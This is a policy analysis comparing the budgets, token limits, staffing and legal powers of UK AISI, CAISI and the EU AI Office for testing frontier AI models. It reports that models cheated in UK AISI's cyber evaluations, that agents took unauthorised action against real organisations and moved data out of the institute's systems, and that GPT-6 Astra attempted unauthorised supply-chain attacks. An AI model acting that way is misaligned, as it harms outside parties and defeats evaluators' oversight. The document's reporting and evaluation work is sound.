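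Until late 2025 the difference seldom mattered, because models tended to lose track of what they had done or get stuck after a mistake, and longer attempts mostly cost more without succeeding more often. But UK AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, found that models released from November 2025 could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allowed. About 8 percent of the institute's tasks were solved only after it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

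UK AISI also measures a model's time horizon, which it defines as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80 percent of the time. On narrow cyber tasks, the best models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours, or nearly two working days, with 50 million. An official who saw only the lower figure might underestimate how much of a hacker's work a model could do.

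A low token budget can also hide progress. One recent model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours with the larger budget, while older models gained less. Over the past year, the trend in the best models' time horizons was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

How much a larger testing budget raises scores depends on the subject. McFadyen and colleagues gave six models much larger budgets than published tests normally allow. Average scores rose by about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, which contains very hard mathematics problems, and on Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge in many fields. They rose by only 1.3 and 0.3 points on two software engineering benchmarks, which already had fairly large budgets, and by 0.3 points on a medical benchmark.

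Hacking is one of the areas where extra tokens help most, perhaps because a model can try an attack and see at once whether it works. All ten models that UK AISI tested on the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token cap, so their scores were minimum estimates of what they could do.

Finding the true maximum success rate gets expensive because each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points. Going from 50 million to 100 million tokens would bring about the same gain as going from 25 million to 50 million, but the extra tokens would cost twice as much.

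The number of attempts an evaluator can afford also affects whether it detects a capability. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that the model had completed The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, in three of its ten attempts. No earlier model had completed it. If Mythos Preview's true success rate is 30 percent, the chance of seeing no success is 70 percent with one attempt, 17 percent with five (0.7⁵) and 3 percent with ten.

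A low token budget can still be useful. UK AISI kept a cap of 2.5 million tokens on one series of tests so that it could compare new models with old ones. Without the cap, the latest models succeeded so often that the institute could not calculate their time horizons. But capped scores can understate what a model could do for a foreign intelligence agency or a rich criminal group, which could spend far more on an attack.

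Better testing methods can save some money. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduced a free tool that ends a series of attempts once the result is precise enough. In trials on public benchmarks, the tool eliminated 57 to 97 percent of the planned runs without affecting the estimated scores. The savings would probably be smaller on a test with only five attempts per task. The tool also must not stop too early when a model rarely succeeds, because one success in several hundred attempts may be what evaluators are looking for.

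### Costs beyond computing

For the tests that UK AISI has described, staff probably cost more than tokens. Specialists build each simulated network by hand, with its own computers, services and weaknesses. Two people working on one for six months, at $250,000 a year each, would cost $250,000. Ten attempts by one model would cost less than $2,000 in tokens. At those prices, an institute could test at least 135 models before it spent as much on tokens as on building the network.

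The simulated network may not stay useful long enough to test 135 models. A later version of Mythos Preview completed both of the networks UK AISI had tested it on. A body that could not afford to replace its tests would be left with ones that every new model passed. The networks also had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected company. It planned to build harder networks with monitoring and real-time responses to attacks.

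Someone also has to check how a model got its score. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations. An expert who spent an hour on the record of each of the 355 attempts would need about nine weeks. At $250,000 a year, that time would cost roughly $43,000, more than running the test at either developer's prices. The institute has released software that helps evaluators choose which records to examine.

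Tests in biology and chemistry have other costs. A model may write a convincing laboratory procedure that fails in practice, and a chatbot that impresses an expert may be of little use to a beginner. The most direct way to find out whether a model helps is to give volunteers a harmless task that needs similar skills, let only some of them use the model, and compare the results. For example, paying 100 volunteers $30 an hour for 40 hours each of laboratory work would cost $120,000, before the cost of supervisors, materials and the laboratory itself.

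Secure facilities became a more pressing expense in 2026. On 28 July, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a cyber test, according to the institute's *Incident Report*. The institute had given the models access to the open internet and turned off some safety filters. Some of the AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. By October the institute had changed its security arrangements but said there was more to do.

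This was the best-funded of the three bodies, so money alone does not guarantee safe testing. But building isolated systems for long tests and paying staff to watch them takes money that would otherwise fund more tests. A body with less money would have to test less or accept a higher risk of a model escaping.

### What each body has tested

The three bodies' records are hard to compare because none has published a full list of its tests.

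| | UK AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | More than 30 systems by December 2025; in 2026, Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra and others | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of unreleased models | No published evaluation known |
| Main subjects | Hacking, chemistry and biology, loss of control, safeguards, persuasion, fraud | Publicly, hacking, software, science, mathematics and political bias | Legal powers cover weapons, hacking, loss of control and manipulation |
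| Time before release | Depends on the developer | Up to 30 days under the voluntary federal framework | No fixed period known |
| Publications | About 40 blog posts from February to October 2026, including some on tools and partnerships | Reports on DeepSeek and Kimi models; a joint report with UK AISI in July 2026 | Guidance and a code of practice |

UK AISI's larger budget shows most clearly in the range of its work. In 2025 it studied whether models could copy themselves, how they persuade people and whether they behave in ways their developers don't intend. In 2026 it added tests of whether models would sabotage safety research, break out of isolated test systems or help with fraud. It also developed new evaluation methods, including in its work on token budgets.

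CAISI's public reports from before mid-2026 are the best evidence of what a government tester can do on a small budget. CAISI compared Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, with others on tests of hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. It also gave the models a "CCP alignment score", a measure of how closely their answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions.

CAISI kept costs down by using many existing benchmarks, so its staff did not have to write thousands of questions. But established benchmarks can become less useful as models improve. In NIST's published results, every model scored between 85 and 90 percent on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, so the test did little to distinguish them. The hacking tests showed larger differences, with scores on one ranging from about 17 to 74 percent.

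CAISI could also do this work without the developers' permission, because anyone can download the Kimi and DeepSeek models it reported on. That made the testing for its public reports cheaper and easier to arrange than testing unreleased American models.

CAISI's results were still useful. In May 2026 it estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). UK AISI later found that the same model was comparable on narrow cyber tasks to Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it. The two estimates are compatible because CAISI measured overall ability and UK AISI measured hacking. A government estimating how soon dangerous hacking skills will be widely available would want both results.

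CAISI also compared prices and found that DeepSeek V4 was more cost-efficient on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model that competed most closely with it on price. DeepSeek V4 ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive, depending on the benchmark. The comparison took little extra testing and helps officials judge which models businesses and attackers are likely to choose.

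The American centre looks far more productive than the British one when the number of tests is compared relative to budget. US AISI and CAISI could have received at most about $36 million by May 2026, or $0.9 million for each of 40 evaluations. That total includes all of the money set aside for 2024 and 2025 and seven months of the 2026 ceiling. UK AISI's budgets for 2024–25 and 2025–26 came to about £134 million ($178 million), or almost $6 million for each of the 30 systems it had studied by December 2025.

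Those averages are hard to interpret. CAISI did not say what it counts as an evaluation, so one could be a few days of standard tests or several weeks of work on a new model. UK AISI's money also pays for grants and for research not tied to any one model. More money has clearly bought a wider range of tests and more work on methods, but the public figures do not show how many more models it has allowed Britain to test.

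What gets published depends even less on the budget. Even before the White House told it to stop releasing reports, CAISI left most of its evaluations unpublished, partly because developers share unreleased models in confidence. In July 2026, after the halt, UK AISI posted on its website a joint assessment with CAISI of Kimi K3's hacking ability. Working with the UK thus made public a small part of CAISI's work that the US government might otherwise have kept private.

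### Limits that money would ease

More money would most directly lift the limits on computing, by paying for larger token budgets, more attempts and tests of more model versions. It would also let evaluators replace tests that have become too easy for models, though building and checking new ones would take time.

Staffing is harder to fix with money because the EU AI Office has fixed pay scales and limited posts, and the House bill on CAISI includes a cap on technical experts.

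More money would help evaluators meet some short deadlines. They can run hundreds of attempts at once if they have enough computing power, and a larger team can read the results faster. But a biology study that recruits and trains volunteers could easily take longer than the 30 days the American framework allows, however much the government paid. Evaluators could prepare such a study in advance, but they would still have to wait for the final model.

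Security clearances cause similar delays. Under the executive order, the federal process for measuring hacking ability is classified, and so is the threshold that determines which models the framework covers, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Even if CAISI offers a researcher an excellent salary, it may still have to wait for a clearance before the researcher can see the most important tests.

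The order did not require the framework to be secret, but in September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not released it. The administration later refused to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, despite a settlement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore still cannot easily check whether 30 days is long enough or whether the threshold leaves out important models.

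### Money or powers

Findings about token budgets are part of the case for prioritizing funding over legal powers or better access. A test that stops at 2.5 million tokens can put a model's time horizon at 2 hours when the model can manage 14-hour tasks with a larger token budget. Legal powers would not correct that error, and better access would help little if evaluators could not afford to run the model for long enough.

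The EU AI Office's record also supports this argument. Its two enforcement units probably cost about as much as CAISI, and the Office has had far stronger powers since August 2026. According to Christoph, it can fine a developer that refuses access to a model up to 1 percent of worldwide turnover or €7.5 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of sales, 1 percent would be about $680 million. Yet the Office has published no evaluations, while CAISI has completed more than 40 and UK AISI has tested dozens of systems, both with access that developers gave voluntarily.

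The comparison is a little unfair to the Office, which had held those powers for only four months by December. Christoph noted that the Commission took months to open its first cases under the Digital Services Act and issued no fines in the first year. The Office may also be examining models without announcing it. Still, it needs more testers to make full use of its right to see a model.

The main argument against prioritising funding is that basic testing is already cheap. At the prices above, running the 71 cyber tasks on ten models would cost at most about 3 percent of CAISI's budget ceiling. The centre's small budget is a serious problem for harder tests, new simulated networks and staff, but it does not explain why the public cannot read the results of tests CAISI has already run.

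UK AISI also depends on voluntary access to models, so even with twice the budget it could still have to wait for American officials or companies to share one. The institute could test Mythos Preview before it was widely available because Anthropic provided it. The American framework could make such access less certain. In August it was unclear whether foreign governments would count among the "trusted partners" that can see models early, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

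Voluntary access has worked better than critics might have expected. Developers have given CAISI unreleased models and often removed safeguards for the tests. But a company has the most reason to refuse access when it expects a bad result, and there is little public evidence of how the arrangement works then. The terms can also change with the government. NIST said in May that CAISI's earlier agreements with developers had been renegotiated to match the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI plan.

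CAISI also cannot delay or prevent a release because of a worrying test result. The White House's voluntary framework gives the US government no authority to do so, according to CADE's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models*. UK AISI has no such power either, though it can persuade a developer to fix a weakness and add pressure by publishing its findings. Better tests are worth less when developers can ignore the results. Of the three bodies, only the EU AI Office can order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model.

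UK AISI's record suggests that evaluators can stay fairly independent without legal powers. OpenAI helps support the institute's alignment research grants, yet in September 2026 the institute reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than OpenAI's earlier models. The institute also published an account of its own security failure. These are only two cases, but they are better evidence of independence than a promise in a founding document.

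The most useful improvement is therefore different for each body. The EU AI Office already has the legal powers, so it most needs people who can run tests. The £120 million announced in October should ease UK AISI's shortage of money, so guaranteed early access to models may now help it more than a further increase. CAISI also needs more money, since it cannot build many new tests or compete for staff on $10 million a year. But allowing it to publish again would cost almost nothing and would let Congress and outside researchers judge what a larger budget might achieve.
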